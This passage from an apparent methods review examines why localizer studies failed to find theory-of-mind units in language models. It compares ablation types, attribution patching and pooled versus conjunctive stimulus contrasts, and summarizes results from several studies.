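$$a\,g \;\text{(zero)}, \qquad (a-\bar{a})\,g \;\text{(mean)}, \qquad (a-a')\,g \;\text{(counterfactual)}$$

Zero ablation sets a unit's activity to 0. Mean ablation sets it to $\bar{a}$, the unit's average activity over many texts. Counterfactual ablation sets it to $a'$, the unit's activity on another version of the same problem with a different correct answer.

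The table applies these formulas to three invented units, with ten stories per set. For simplicity, $a'$ comes from the photograph story, and the mean covers both sets.

| Unit | Activity: belief, photograph | Standard deviation | Gradient | t | Loss: zero | Loss: mean | Loss: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects words for people | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
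| Helps work out the belief | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always highly active | 10, 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The localizer would select the word detector and narrowly miss the unit that works out the belief, since noise alone puts the cutoff at about 2.55. The third unit would qualify for a control group with small t-values, where zeroing it would do more damage than zeroing the other two together. (A change of 10 is too large for the formula to be accurate, but the damage could still be severe.)

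Transformers often have a few positions whose values are far larger than the rest on almost any text. Suppose that one position in Llama-3-8B has such values in 30 of the 32 blocks. It would count as 30 units, and a random 1% of units would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. With three random sets, as AlKhamissi and colleagues used, the chance that at least one set includes such a unit is about 60%. If removing that set severely damaged performance, it could dominate the average for random units. This might be why Qwen2.5-3B lost 35 points on false-belief questions when random units were removed and only 5 when its ToM units were removed, but that is a guess.

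In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) avoid zeroing units in their main experiments because zero can lie outside a unit's normal range, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with what the unit normally does. They use counterfactual ablation instead, and they repeated the experiment with all three methods in Qwen2.5-32B.

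Their units are neurons inside the feed-forward layers. They selected these neurons by attribution patching on one task and tested them on other tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual: same, different | Mean: same, different | Zero: same, different |
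|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6, 0.4 | 6.2, 0.6 | 8.5, 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9, 2.7 | 8.0, 0.6 | 6.2, 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9, 3.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 3.7, 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6, 1.5 | 1.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 |

Zeroing gives the same overall pattern as the other methods, so it doesn't necessarily hide specialization. But its effects are much smaller than those of counterfactual ablation, which removes information and also pushes the model toward a wrong answer. Zeroing these neurons also probably disrupts the model less than zeroing block outputs, since many feed-forward neurons are already near zero on a typical token.

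An effect of 1.5 points would have been very hard to detect in the earlier experiments. Across the ten models of AlKhamissi and colleagues, the difference between ablating ToM units and random units on false-belief questions had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the eleven models of Jamaa and colleagues varied as much, the average difference would have needed to exceed about 8 points to be significant. Leaving out Qwen2.5-3B, the outlier, lowers that threshold to between 3 and 4 points. Averaging over fifteen random sets should also have reduced the variation, but a small real effect could still easily have been missed.

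### When a few parameters disrupt everything

An ablation can also do far more damage than a random one without revealing anything specific to the task. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the Wu and colleagues who studied circuits) provide an example in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. They looked for the parameters most important for ToM, rather than for units.

For each parameter, they estimated how much a small change would increase the model's error on stories about false and true beliefs. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that were also among the most sensitive on ordinary web text, and replaced each remaining one with the average of the other parameters in the same matrix. They tried different shares of the parameters, up to 0.005%, and reported the one that lowered ToM performance most, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

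Changing the selected parameters lowered the average score of 14 models from 57% to 46%, while changing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025), a news report on the study, describes the selected parameters as "primarily dedicated to social reasoning".

The published scores don't support that description. Only two of the eight kinds of story in the test involve a false belief. In the other six, the character knows the truth, for example because James watches Linda move his keys. Averaged over the 14 models, false-belief scores fell from 41% to 32% and true-belief scores from 63% to 50%, a drop of about a fifth in each case. If the parameters mainly represented false beliefs, the false-belief scores should have fallen by a larger proportion.

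The damage also extended beyond ToM. Most models did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and most got worse at repeating a text, especially a long one. Petrova reports this wider damage too.

Wu, Guo and colleagues trace it to how the models represent word order. All 14 models use rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers at different speeds. The sensitive parameters were concentrated around pairs with much larger values than the others. Overwriting these parameters also disturbed attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of a head's attention when no other token is more relevant. In one layer, more than 30% of the sinks shifted, and some heads began attending to punctuation instead.

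Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary embedding, had no comparable set of parameters. Its ToM score rose from 62% to 63% after the same procedure. One model with a very different architecture is weak evidence about the role of rotary embedding, but the result fits the explanation.

One of the researchers says in a Stevens Institute of Technology statement that the models make social inferences using patterns for tracking the positions of words and the relationships between them. On this reading, the parameters matter for ToM because a model must track a story before it can reason about its characters.

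The researchers had tried to exclude general language parameters, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed nearly constant in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose only from 6.25 to 6.44. Anyone running a localizer study with only random units and perplexity as controls could therefore mistake general damage for a loss of ToM. Testing the ablated model on unrelated tasks, as Han and colleagues did, is a much better safeguard.

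### Responding differently without affecting the answer

Unlike a localizer's t-test, attribution patching also takes into account whether a unit affects the answer. It multiplies the difference in the unit's activity by the gradient:

$$\text{attribution} = (a - a')\,g$$

Han and colleagues illustrate this with "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key", but only those that also influence the choice between "are" and "is" get a high attribution score.

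The same could be true of belief stories. A unit might respond to every story about someone's thoughts because such stories tend to continue with certain words, yet have no effect on the model's answer about where the character will look. Using more kinds of ToM stories would exclude units that respond only to outdated beliefs or to shoes, but the localizer would still select this one.

A researcher could separate the two problems by keeping the stories narrow and changing only the selection rule. Attribution patching needs pairs of prompts with different correct answers, which the belief and photograph stories don't provide, but the researcher could write a second version of each belief story in which the character sees the object move. If the units selected by attribution patching on these pairs passed the ablation test while those selected by t did not, the selection rule would have been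 a large part of the problem.

The study by Han and colleagues doesn't show whether the stimulus set is to blame, because it changed the stimuli, the selection rule, the intervention and the level of analysis at once. *On Emergent Social World Models* kept the t-test, block outputs and zeroing but used a much larger stimulus set. Ablating its ToM units hurt ToM performance somewhat more than ablating the control units. The t-test can therefore find units that matter for ToM, although that study also changed the control group and the token at which it measured activity.

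Attribution patching assumes that the effect of changing a unit is roughly proportional to the size of the change, which may be wrong for large changes. It also examines each unit separately, so it can underestimate the importance of units that can replace one another.

### Looking at the wrong level

A block output contains contributions from all the blocks before it, so zeroing one of its positions removes everything earlier blocks added there, some of which may have nothing to do with ToM. Zeroing a neuron inside a feed-forward layer removes only that neuron's contribution.

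The network may also spread information about a belief over a whole list instead of storing it in a few positions. Suppose belief stories shift each of the 4,096 numbers in a list by 0.1 standard deviations, with independent noise. A method that combined all the numbers could easily separate the two kinds of story, because the total shift is $0.1 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 6.4$ standard deviations. But with ten stories per set, the expected t of each unit would be only about 0.2.

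About 1,100 stories per set would raise the expected t to 2.33, the level that 1% of noise units exceed in large sets. So a larger set could reveal the shift without being broader. But the ablation would still do little, because zeroing 1% of the units in a block would leave 99.5% of the shift's length. No stimulus set can fix that, so the researcher would have to remove the shared direction from the block's whole list of activations instead of zeroing a few of them.

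The analysis could also look at attention heads or learned features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the first. If using the original belief and photograph stories selected heads or features that passed the ablation test, the choice of block outputs would explain the failure better than the stories would.

The number of units selected also matters. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.05% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, tasks in the same domain lost 12.9 times as much accuracy as tasks in other domains. The ratio fell to 4.7 at 1% and 2.6 at 5%. The additional neurons were less specialized. Always selecting 1% of units, as the localizer studies usually did, may therefore mix a small specialized set with more general units. However, the percentages in Han and colleagues' study aren't directly comparable to those in the localizer studies, because Han and colleagues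 counted only neurons with positive attribution scores.

### Letters and likelihoods

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers. Jamaa and colleagues instead scored the answer letter the model wrote, for practical reasons. ToMi answers are one or two tokens long, FanToM answers are whole sentences, and some mathematics answers are formulas. Using letters gave all the benchmarks the same format and made the evaluation faster.

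However, an ablation can interfere with writing the answer letter. If a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly starts failing to write a valid letter 10% of the time, its score drops to 72%. If it starts to choose "A" every time, its score on a balanced two-option test drops to 50%, even if it can still reason about beliefs. Either failure could occur after ablating ToM units or random units, and could hide a smaller difference between the effects of the two ablations.

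Likelihood scoring has the opposite weakness, because a damaged model may still give the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong one, even if it would write nonsense when asked to answer. Longer options also tend to have lower total probabilities, which is why *On Emergent Social World Models* averages over the tokens in each option.

The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the ToM localizer also failed in most of the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues scored by likelihood. A researcher could measure how much the scoring contributed to the later null result by scoring the same ablated models both ways and counting the invalid replies. The stimuli and selected units would stay the same, so any difference would come from the scoring.

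### Perhaps there are no dedicated units

The localizers may also have found no ToM units because the models have none. A model could answer ToM questions with the same mechanisms it uses to keep track of objects and of who said what, and to predict a plausible next sentence. The wide damage in the study by Wu, Guo and colleagues fits this possibility, as does the loss of entity tracking in *On Emergent Social World Models*.

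The models seem likely to have some parts specialized for mathematics. Han and colleagues found neurons that mattered much more for formal reasoning than for other tasks. Jamaa and colleagues also tested four of the six models in that study: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The arithmetic localizer therefore probably missed something in at least some of these models.

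The evidence on ToM is weaker. Social reasoning neurons had the smallest effect on other tasks in their own domain. Averaged over the six models, the difference between their effects on social tasks and on other tasks was not significant (p = 0.07, or 0.15 when the researchers compared the effects of social and other neurons on social tasks). With only nine social tasks, the test may have missed a real difference. Only one of the nine is about what someone believes, and none uses the classic story about an object that is moved while its owner is away. Most are about emotions, goals, relationships and social norms, so even a clear result would not have shown that the models have units for false beliefs.

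The answer may also differ between models, because a localizer can't find units for a capability that a model lacks. In GPT-2, which performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found a division between language and everything else, but none between formal, physical and social reasoning.

### What a broader set could fix

| Possible fault | Would a broader set fix it? | Change to test while keeping the original stimuli | Result that would point to this fault |
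|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control units | No | Use units with small absolute t and similar average activity | The top units do more damage than the new controls |
| Zeroing | No | Replace activity with its average | The top units now do more damage than random ones |
| Selection by response alone | Partly | Select by attribution patching, with a second version of each belief story | The new units matter for the task |
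| Wrong level of analysis | No, although a larger set can reveal small differences | Select neurons, heads or features | The new parts matter for the task |
| Scoring by letter | No | Score the same models by likelihood | A difference appears between top and random units |
| No dedicated units | No | Try all of the above | None of them finds specialized parts |

The last result alone would not prove that there are no dedicated units, because narrow stimuli could also prevent every method from finding them. A negative result from a broader set would be more convincing.

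The method may also have several faults at once. For example, a broad set could select better units, but zeroing them could still hide their importance. A researcher could test for this by combining narrow or broad stimuli with selection by t or by attribution, and with zero or mean ablation, which requires only eight versions of the experiment in each model. If the broad set did better under all four combinations of selection and ablation, narrow stimuli would be part of the problem. If it did better only with attribution or mean ablation, broadening the stimuli alone would achieve little.

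## What would a broader stimulus set need to vary, and what should it hold fixed?

A broader set needs to cover the whole capability and vary surface features independently of it. Adding new kinds of stories and sums to a localizer isn't enough, because each new kind can bring its own confounds. The set also needs several kinds of control, and researchers should hold back some kinds of stimuli for testing.

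### Covering the capability

Theory of mind includes much more than recognizing false beliefs. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) found 220 measures in 830 studies and sorted what the measures assess into seven categories, a scheme known as ATOMS ("Aspects in Theory Of Mind Space").

*On Emergent Social World Models* uses ATOMS to plan four localizers with 1,400 stimuli in total, 100 in each of 14 sets. The table shows which aspects the six target sets cover, according to the researchers' own classification.

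| Aspect | What the reader has to work out | Target stories that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What someone takes to be true | False beliefs, economic games |
| Percepts | What someone has or hasn't seen | False beliefs, economic games |
| Desires | What someone wants | Desires, economic games |
| Intentions | What someone means to do | Desires, lies, irony, moral decisions |
| Emotions | What someone feels | Economic games |
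| Knowledge | What someone knows | Moral decisions |
| Non-literal communication | What a speaker means by irony, a joke or a lie | Lies, irony |

By this classification, the standard belief stories cover only beliefs and percepts. The larger set covers all seven aspects, but emotions appear only in economic games and knowledge only in moral decisions. A unit that seems to respond to emotions might therefore be responding to money instead. Each aspect should appear in at least two otherwise different kinds of story, so that it isn't confounded with a single topic.

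An MD localizer needs several kinds of task, each in an easy and a hard version. Fedorenko and colleagues built all seven tasks in their 2013 study this way. One of them, according to *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field*, was a Stroop task, in which people typically name the ink color of a word that names a different color. The easy and hard versions of a task share most of their material, so subtracting the response to one from the response to the other removes much of what is specific to words, colors or numbers.

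*Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* shows how much results depend on this choice of control. When the researchers contrasted hard and easy versions of visual and auditory tasks, the two kinds of task produced almost identical activity across the brain. To find regions biased toward sight or hearing, they instead compared a single task with a baseline in which people only looked at a fixed point.

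*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a much looser control for its MD localizer, contrasting mathematics questions with the false-belief and false-photograph questions. The two sets differ in topic, type of reasoning and the presence of numbers, as well as in difficulty. The study reports a strong preference for mathematics among 586 units (t = 34.9). But that test treats the units as the sample, so it shows only that these units consistently prefer this set of mathematics questions. Units that merely detect numbers could show the same preference.

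For a language model, a researcher could write pairs like these, in which the easy and hard versions look alike:

| Task | Easy | Hard | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 142 + 135 | 167 + 158 | Three-digit numbers and answers |
| Multiplication | 20 × 30 | 17 × 34 | Two-digit numbers, three-digit answers |
| Memory | Repeat eight words in order | Repeat them backwards | The eight words |
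| Logic | Ann is taller than Bea. Bea is taller than Cy. Who is tallest? | Bea is taller than Cy. Ann is taller than Bea. Who is tallest? | Every word |

The researcher would have to check that the model makes more mistakes on the hard versions. Some confounds would remain. For example, the hard additions contain larger final digits, because a sum can't require carrying without them. But the memory and logic problems contain no digits, so a unit that responds to large digits wouldn't respond more to the hard versions of those problems than to the easy ones.

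### Crossing the capability with the wording

A crossed design includes every combination of the three features that set the belief stories apart from the photograph stories: the need to work out a mental state, the presence of people, and verbs such as "believe". The table gives four versions of one plot, each with two questions, making eight prompts.

| People present | Mental verb present | Story | Mental state needed | Mental state not needed |
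|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ida wants to eat soon. She leaves her keys in the bowl and goes outside. Leo moves them to the drawer. | Ida will look for her keys in the … | At first, Ida's keys were in the … |
| Yes | No | Ida has to eat soon. She leaves her keys in the bowl and goes outside. Leo moves them to the drawer. | Ida will look for her keys in the … | At first, Ida's keys were in the … |
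| No | Yes | A dog wants to eat soon. It leaves its ball in the basket and goes outside. A cat moves it to the corner. | The dog will look for its ball in the … | At first, the dog's ball was in the … |
| No | No | A dog has to eat soon. It leaves its ball in the basket and goes outside. A cat moves it to the corner. | The dog will look for its ball in the … | At first, the dog's ball was in the … |

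Both questions about a story have the same correct answer, the object's first location, so a unit that only helps produce the word "bowl" will respond equally to both. But a model could answer every question here by naming the first location. The researcher should add stories in which Ida watches Leo move the keys, and pair the question about where she will look with one about where the keys are now, so that both answers are "drawer". ToMi, the benchmark of stories about moved objects, already includes true beliefs and questions about an object's first and current locations.

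To see what the crossing achieves, let $M$, $P$ and $V$ be 1 when a prompt needs a mental state, mentions people or contains a mental verb, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a unit's activity is

$$a = \beta + \tau M + \sigma_P P + \sigma_V V + \varepsilon$$

The contrast between belief and photograph stories changes all three features together, so it measures $\tau + \sigma_P + \sigma_V$. In the crossed design, the researcher subtracts the average of the four kinds of prompt with $M = 0$ from the average of the four with $M = 1$. People and mental verbs are equally common in both groups, so only $\tau$ remains. Grouping the same prompts by $P$ or $V$ instead isolates the other two effects.

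The next table applies this to four invented units.

| What the unit responds to | Single contrast | Mental-state effect | People effect | Verb effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needing a mental state | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mental verbs | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Needing a mental state, but only if people are present | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The crossed design separates the four units, which all get the same score from the single contrast. The researcher should also look beyond the three averages, because the fourth unit's mental-state effect is 0.4 in the stories about people and 0 in the stories about animals.

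Crossing the features doesn't require a larger set to measure the main effects. With 25 plots in eight versions each, there are 200 prompts, and each main effect compares 100 of them with the other 100. If the noise is independent, the standard error for the difference between the mental-state effects in people and animals is twice that of a main effect, so matching the precision takes four times as many prompts. Because the eight versions of a plot aren't independent samples of stories, the researcher should calculate the effects for each plot and then test how consistent they are across the 25 plots.

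The design can't fully cross agents with mental states, because any story that requires a mental state must include an agent that has it. The photograph stories can provide a comparison without agents, but they can't show how the effects of agents and mental states interact.

### A different control for each rival explanation

Several controls can partly substitute for a fully crossed design. The false-belief localizer in *On Emergent Social World Models*, for example, has four control sets based on an earlier brain study.

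| Control set | Example | What it shares with a false-belief story |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated pictures and records | An old bus schedule shows the wrong departure time | An outdated version of the world |
| Descriptions of people | Nora wears a yellow raincoat | People |
| Mechanical causes | A bottle of soda bursts in a freezer | A hidden cause that the reader has to infer |
| Descriptions of other things | Penguins swim with their wings | Facts to understand and remember |

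How a researcher combines the controls determines which explanations the comparison can rule out. Suppose people appear in every target story and in half of the control stories. Comparing the targets with all the controls together leaves half of the effect of mentioning people. Comparing them with only the descriptions of people removes that effect, but leaves the effect of an outdated record. A unit has to respond more strongly to the targets than to each type of control separately before the researcher can rule out all these explanations.

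A control can also introduce a confound if its correct answers differ from those of the target condition. The localizer for lies and irony asks whether a remark in each story was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The correct answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for target stories and "literal" or "meaningless" for control stories. The localizer uses activity from just before the answer, so it may have selected units that prepare particular words. This would fit the finding that the selected units were concentrated in the last blocks, although other explanations are possible.

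### The same story with another question

The closest match keeps the whole story and changes only the question. The economic-game localizer does this by asking either what Ben believes about Nora's offer or how much money he will have. Both questions come with the same instructions, which explain the rules of the game. GPT-5 wrote the stories and then a control question for each one.

This design also reduces noise, because the researcher can compare each prompt with its partner in a paired t-test. If a unit's activity has variance $s^2$ in both conditions and a correlation of $r$ between partners, the variance of the difference is

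$$s_d^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

At a correlation of 0.8, 100 pairs give the same precision as 500 unpaired prompts in each set.

A researcher could match the questions about Nora and Ben more closely. One might ask how much Ben thinks Nora chose to offer him, and the other how much his screen shows, each with "1 euro" and "10 euros" as options. The correct answer to both is 1 euro. The pair would also reproduce within a single story the original contrast between a false belief and a false record.

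Both localizers can be called "paired", but the paired stories in the moral-decision localizer share a setting, which is a much weaker form of matching. In the printed target story, Anna knows that a rock ledge is dangerous and urges her friend onto it. In the control story, Anna steps onto the ledge herself. By a count of the printed texts, the target story has 89 words and the control story has 58. Only the target story uses the word "believes", and only its question calls for a moral judgment.

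In Spunt and Adolphs's Why/How task, described by Jacoby and colleagues, participants see a photograph of someone's action and judge either how the person is performing it or why. The photograph is the same for both judgments, so its content can't explain a difference in brain activity between them. The "why" judgments activated largely the same regions as the false-belief stories, but with a different pattern inside those regions.

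Some closely matched pairs are unsuitable for a localizer. Han and colleagues built 46 tasks from minimal pairs, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, that differ slightly but have different answers. These pairs suit attribution patching, but a t-test on them would find little that is specific to mathematics, because both problems require addition. A localizer needs pairs in which one item requires the capability and the other requires less of it or none.

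### Keeping whole story types for the test

The held-out stimuli need to include whole types of story that were not used to select the units. *On Emergent Social World Models* repeatedly selected units with 90% of a localizer's stimuli and tested them on the other 10%, so the same types of story appeared in both sets.

With four localizers, the researchers could select units using three and test those units on the fourth, holding out each localizer in turn. A unit that tracks money would lose its advantage when the test contains no economic games. But leaving the games out of the selection would also leave out emotions, because no other target set covers them. If the selected units then failed on the games, the researchers couldn't tell whether the new format or the emotions were responsible. Covering emotions in a second kind of story would solve this problem.

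Some test prompts should also use an instruction and an answer format that played no part in selecting the units. All the stimuli in that study share one general instruction and one layout, and every localizer except the one for lies and irony asks the model to complete a sentence with one of two options. Even a test on a new kind of story would leave those features unchanged.

### How brain researchers broadened their localizers

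For their proposed ToM localizer, Jamaa and colleagues point to the stories in *Distinct roles of the 'Shared Pain' and 'Theory of Mind' networks* (Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe, 2012). The full set has 144 stories, with painful and painless versions of 24 stories about physical events, 24 about emotions and 24 about false beliefs. The 48 painful and 48 painless stories that Jamaa and colleagues mention are the ones about physical events and emotions.

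The two versions of a story share the same people, setting and most of their words. In one pair, John proposes to his girlfriend on a hike. She cries in both versions, but turns him down in one and accepts in the other. In a physical pair, Joe slides to win the ball in a game of soccer and either breaks his ankle or gets up and plays on. A unit that only detects people should respond about equally to both versions, so requiring units to pass this contrast as well as the original one would remove a serious confound.

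However, it might also remove the units that Jamaa and colleagues want to find. A reader has to think about John's feelings whether he is miserable or delighted, so a unit that tracks feelings of every kind would respond to both versions of his story. The contrast between pain and no pain would exclude that unit and favor units that respond to suffering. Including the false-belief pairs would likewise exclude a unit that tracks beliefs, because Ellen is wrong about her exam results in both versions of her story.

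The physical stories are also a poor choice for a ToM localizer. When Bruneau and colleagues scanned 41 people, stories about physical pain activated the "shared pain" network, which responds both to one's own pain and to the pain of others. Responses to emotional suffering overlapped substantially with the ToM network. Combining the 48 painful stories into one target set would mix the two kinds of response.

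Jacoby and colleagues avoided this problem by contrasting ten of the emotional stories with ten of the physical ones. Both sets describe people having a bad time, but the emotional stories depend more on what the person thinks and feels. They compared this contrast with the standard belief contrast in 20 people. They divided the number of brain voxels that responded to both tasks by the number that responded in both halves of the scan, a rough limit on the overlap they could expect to observe. The result ranged from 59% to 95% across seven ToM regions and was 90% in the right temporo-parietal junction.

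The two tasks still produced small, reliable differences. The average location of the response shifted in the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, and the detailed pattern of activity differed between the tasks in six of the seven regions. Jacoby and colleagues suggest the controls may explain this, since one task subtracts stories about physical pain and the other subtracts stories about photographs.

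Such differences matter more for language models because researchers have no known regions to rely on. If two contrasts select different units, they have to decide which list to trust.

A later study, *How We Know It Hurts* (Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe, 2013), used stories that don't fit into two categories. It scanned 41 people as they read 96 stories that ranged from neutral to extremely negative, then related the brain's response to each story to other participants' ratings of it. A localizer could use ordinary fiction in the same way. Readers could rate how much each passage depends on beliefs, emotions or physical events, and a regression could estimate the effect of each, as long as the ratings don't rise and fall together.

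### Pooling or conjunction

A researcher with several contrasts can either pool them or require a conjunction. To pool them, the researcher puts all the target stimuli into one set and all the control stimuli into another, then calculates one t-value per unit. For a conjunction, the researcher calculates a separate t-value for each contrast and judges the unit by the lowest one, called the minimum statistic.

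For two contrasts of equal size, if the unit's activity is about equally variable in all the sets, the two scores are approximately

$$t_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{t_1 + t_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t_{\text{conjunction}} = \min(t_1, t_2)$$

| Unit | First contrast | Second contrast | Pooled | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| C | 6.0 | −5.0 | 0.7 | −5.0 |

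Pooling ranks A above B, although A responds in only one contrast. With a threshold of 2.33, which 1% of noise units exceed in large sets, only B passes the conjunction. B is the better candidate for a unit that serves both kinds of task. A may respond to something specific to the first contrast, such as people or long numbers.

*Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) explains that to conclude that a unit responds in every contrast, we need each t-value to pass the usual threshold by itself. The contrasts don't have to be independent, so several of them can share a control set.

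An older method in widely used brain-imaging software tested a different claim. It calculated how often the lowest t-value would be as high as the one observed if none of the effects were real. With two independent contrasts, both t-values exceed 0.76 by chance only 5% of the time, so a unit with t-values of 6.0 and 0.8 would pass. But passing is evidence only that at least one of the effects is real. With eight independent contrasts, the threshold falls to about −0.5, and a unit could pass without a positive response in any of them. Nichols and colleagues surveyed imaging studies and found that researchers very often misread this test as evidence that all the effects were real.

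The pooled and conjunctive versions of the false-belief localizer in *On Emergent Social World Models* shared about half of their units. The conjunction compares both target sets with all four control sets and keeps the lowest of the eight t-values. The published procedure then ranks units by the absolute value of that minimum, so unit C would score 5.0 and outrank B, even though C responds in opposite directions in the two contrasts. If the code follows the published formula, the conjunction can include such units. Requiring the same sign in every contrast before taking the smallest absolute t-value would exclude them.

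Researchers can also choose a rule between the two. In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) instead ask whether there are at least $k$ effects. For example, a researcher might accept a unit that responds to five of the seven aspects of ToM if expecting a response to all seven seems unreasonable.

Conjunctions have worked well for the MD network. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) combined three contrasts in 449 people and found a core of ten areas in each hemisphere.

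Even a conjunction across many tasks can't remove a confound that they all share. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* mapped the brain regions that were active in all 12 parts of an intelligence test. The activity maps for any two parts overlapped by at least 70% on the Dice coefficient, which divides the shared area by the average size of the two maps. But the researchers compared the tasks with rest, so all 12 contrasts included seeing the problems and giving answers, along with any general reasoning. The maps were also averages over people, which can exaggerate the overlap.

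### What breadth costs

A conjunction, which requires a unit to pass every contrast, misses more real units as contrasts are added. If a unit has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent contrasts, it has only a 17% chance of passing them all. At the usual 5% threshold, raising that chance back to 80% would take nearly twice as many stimuli per set. Contrasts that share stimuli are correlated, which reduces the loss. In the cross-validation test of *On Emergent Social World Models*, units from the conjunctive localizers showed a significant difference in only five to seven of ten rounds, compared with at least eight for the pooled and paired localizers.

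A larger set also needs more quality control. The researchers generated their 1,400 stimuli with GPT-5 and acknowledge that nobody has tested them in a brain scanner. They compared the synthetic stories with the originals by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the two groups looked similar in all but one set. This comparison can reveal a change of topic, but it can't show that a story requires ToM or that its control doesn't.

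The descriptions of people were the exception. The original items describe only physical appearance, while the synthetic ones also mention habits and other characteristics. In the printed example, Nora never goes out in the rain without her "favorite" outfit, which tells the reader what she likes. The question asks only about the color of her raincoat, so the researchers consider the item a suitable control. But a model could still represent Nora's preference while processing the text, and the subtraction would then remove part of the response that the localizer is meant to find.

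The 100 synthetic false-belief stories may also be less varied than their number suggests. GPT-5 wrote them from a pool of six original stories, and each prompt included five examples and an instruction to follow their structure. Human ratings would be a cheap first check of these stories. For the pain stories, Bruneau and colleagues collected 60 people's ratings of each story for physical pain and another 60 ratings for emotional suffering, and discarded about 15% of the responses as careless or extreme.

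The hardest problem is deciding how broad the capability is. The MD network is by definition active in many kinds of demanding task, so units that responded only to arithmetic would not be MD units. ATOMS classifies what ToM tests measure, which does not imply that the same units are involved in all of them. Understanding irony, for example, may have little in common with working out what someone can see. If so, requiring units to respond to all seven aspects might select none, while pooling the aspects would select a mixture of units with unrelated functions.

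If no units passed all seven contrasts, that wouldn't show that no units respond to all seven aspects. Even if each contrast independently had an 80% chance of detecting such a unit, requiring all seven would miss 79% of them. Researchers would learn more by selecting units separately for each aspect and testing each group on new stories about the other six. If the units selected for beliefs also responded to percepts but not to irony, researchers could label them more narrowly and stop looking for a single set of ToM units.

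## What have larger and more varied stimulus sets found?

Several studies with larger stimulus sets have found units or neurons that matter for the tasks used to select them. The evidence of specialization is strong for formal reasoning and language but much weaker for theory of mind (ToM). One study ran narrow and broad ToM localizers on the same models, and the broadest did no better than its control.

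### Eight ToM localizers on the same models

*On Emergent Social World Models* tested whether language models use the same units for ToM and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It ran ablations on 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was tested only on the ToM and pragmatics benchmarks where it had scored above chance, which came to 19 to 24 per model. This rule ensures that scores have room to fall, but it also means that only six of the models were tested on ToMi, the benchmark on which the ten-story localizer had mostly failed.

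The researchers derived eight localizers from their 1,400 stimuli. Five pool all the target and control stimuli they use, and three require a conjunction. For each localizer, the researchers compared zeroing the selected units, at most 1% of the model, to zeroing the same number of control units that had small t-values.

Averaged over all models and localizers, ablating the ToM units lowered ToM performance by 0.06 more than ablating the control units (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.11). These numbers are regression coefficients, not accuracy points. If they are log-odds, as is usual in this type of regression, a difference of 0.06 would lower a score of 70% by about 1.3 percentage points.

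The table shows the ToM results for each localizer. The control column is the difference between the two published estimates.

| Localizer | Stimuli | Loss: ToM units | Loss: control units | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 200 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| False beliefs and desires, pooled | 600 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) |
| False beliefs and desires, conjunction | 600 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) |
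| Lies and irony, pooled | 400 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| Lies and irony, conjunction | 400 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) |
| Moral decisions | 200 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) |
| Beliefs, desires, lies and irony, conjunction | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) |
| Everything, pooled | 1,400 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |

The economic games localizer accounts for nearly all of the average effect. Without it, the mean difference across the other seven is about 0.01. The false-belief localizer also beat its control, clearly when pooled and marginally as a conjunction, but the other five localizers did not.

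The pooled localizer is the broadest of the eight, so its failure is the most relevant result for the proposal to broaden stimulus sets. Dilution may explain part of this failure. A unit that responds only to false beliefs responds in just one of the six target sets, which reduces its average difference to a sixth. Units that respond weakly to many kinds of story can then outrank it.

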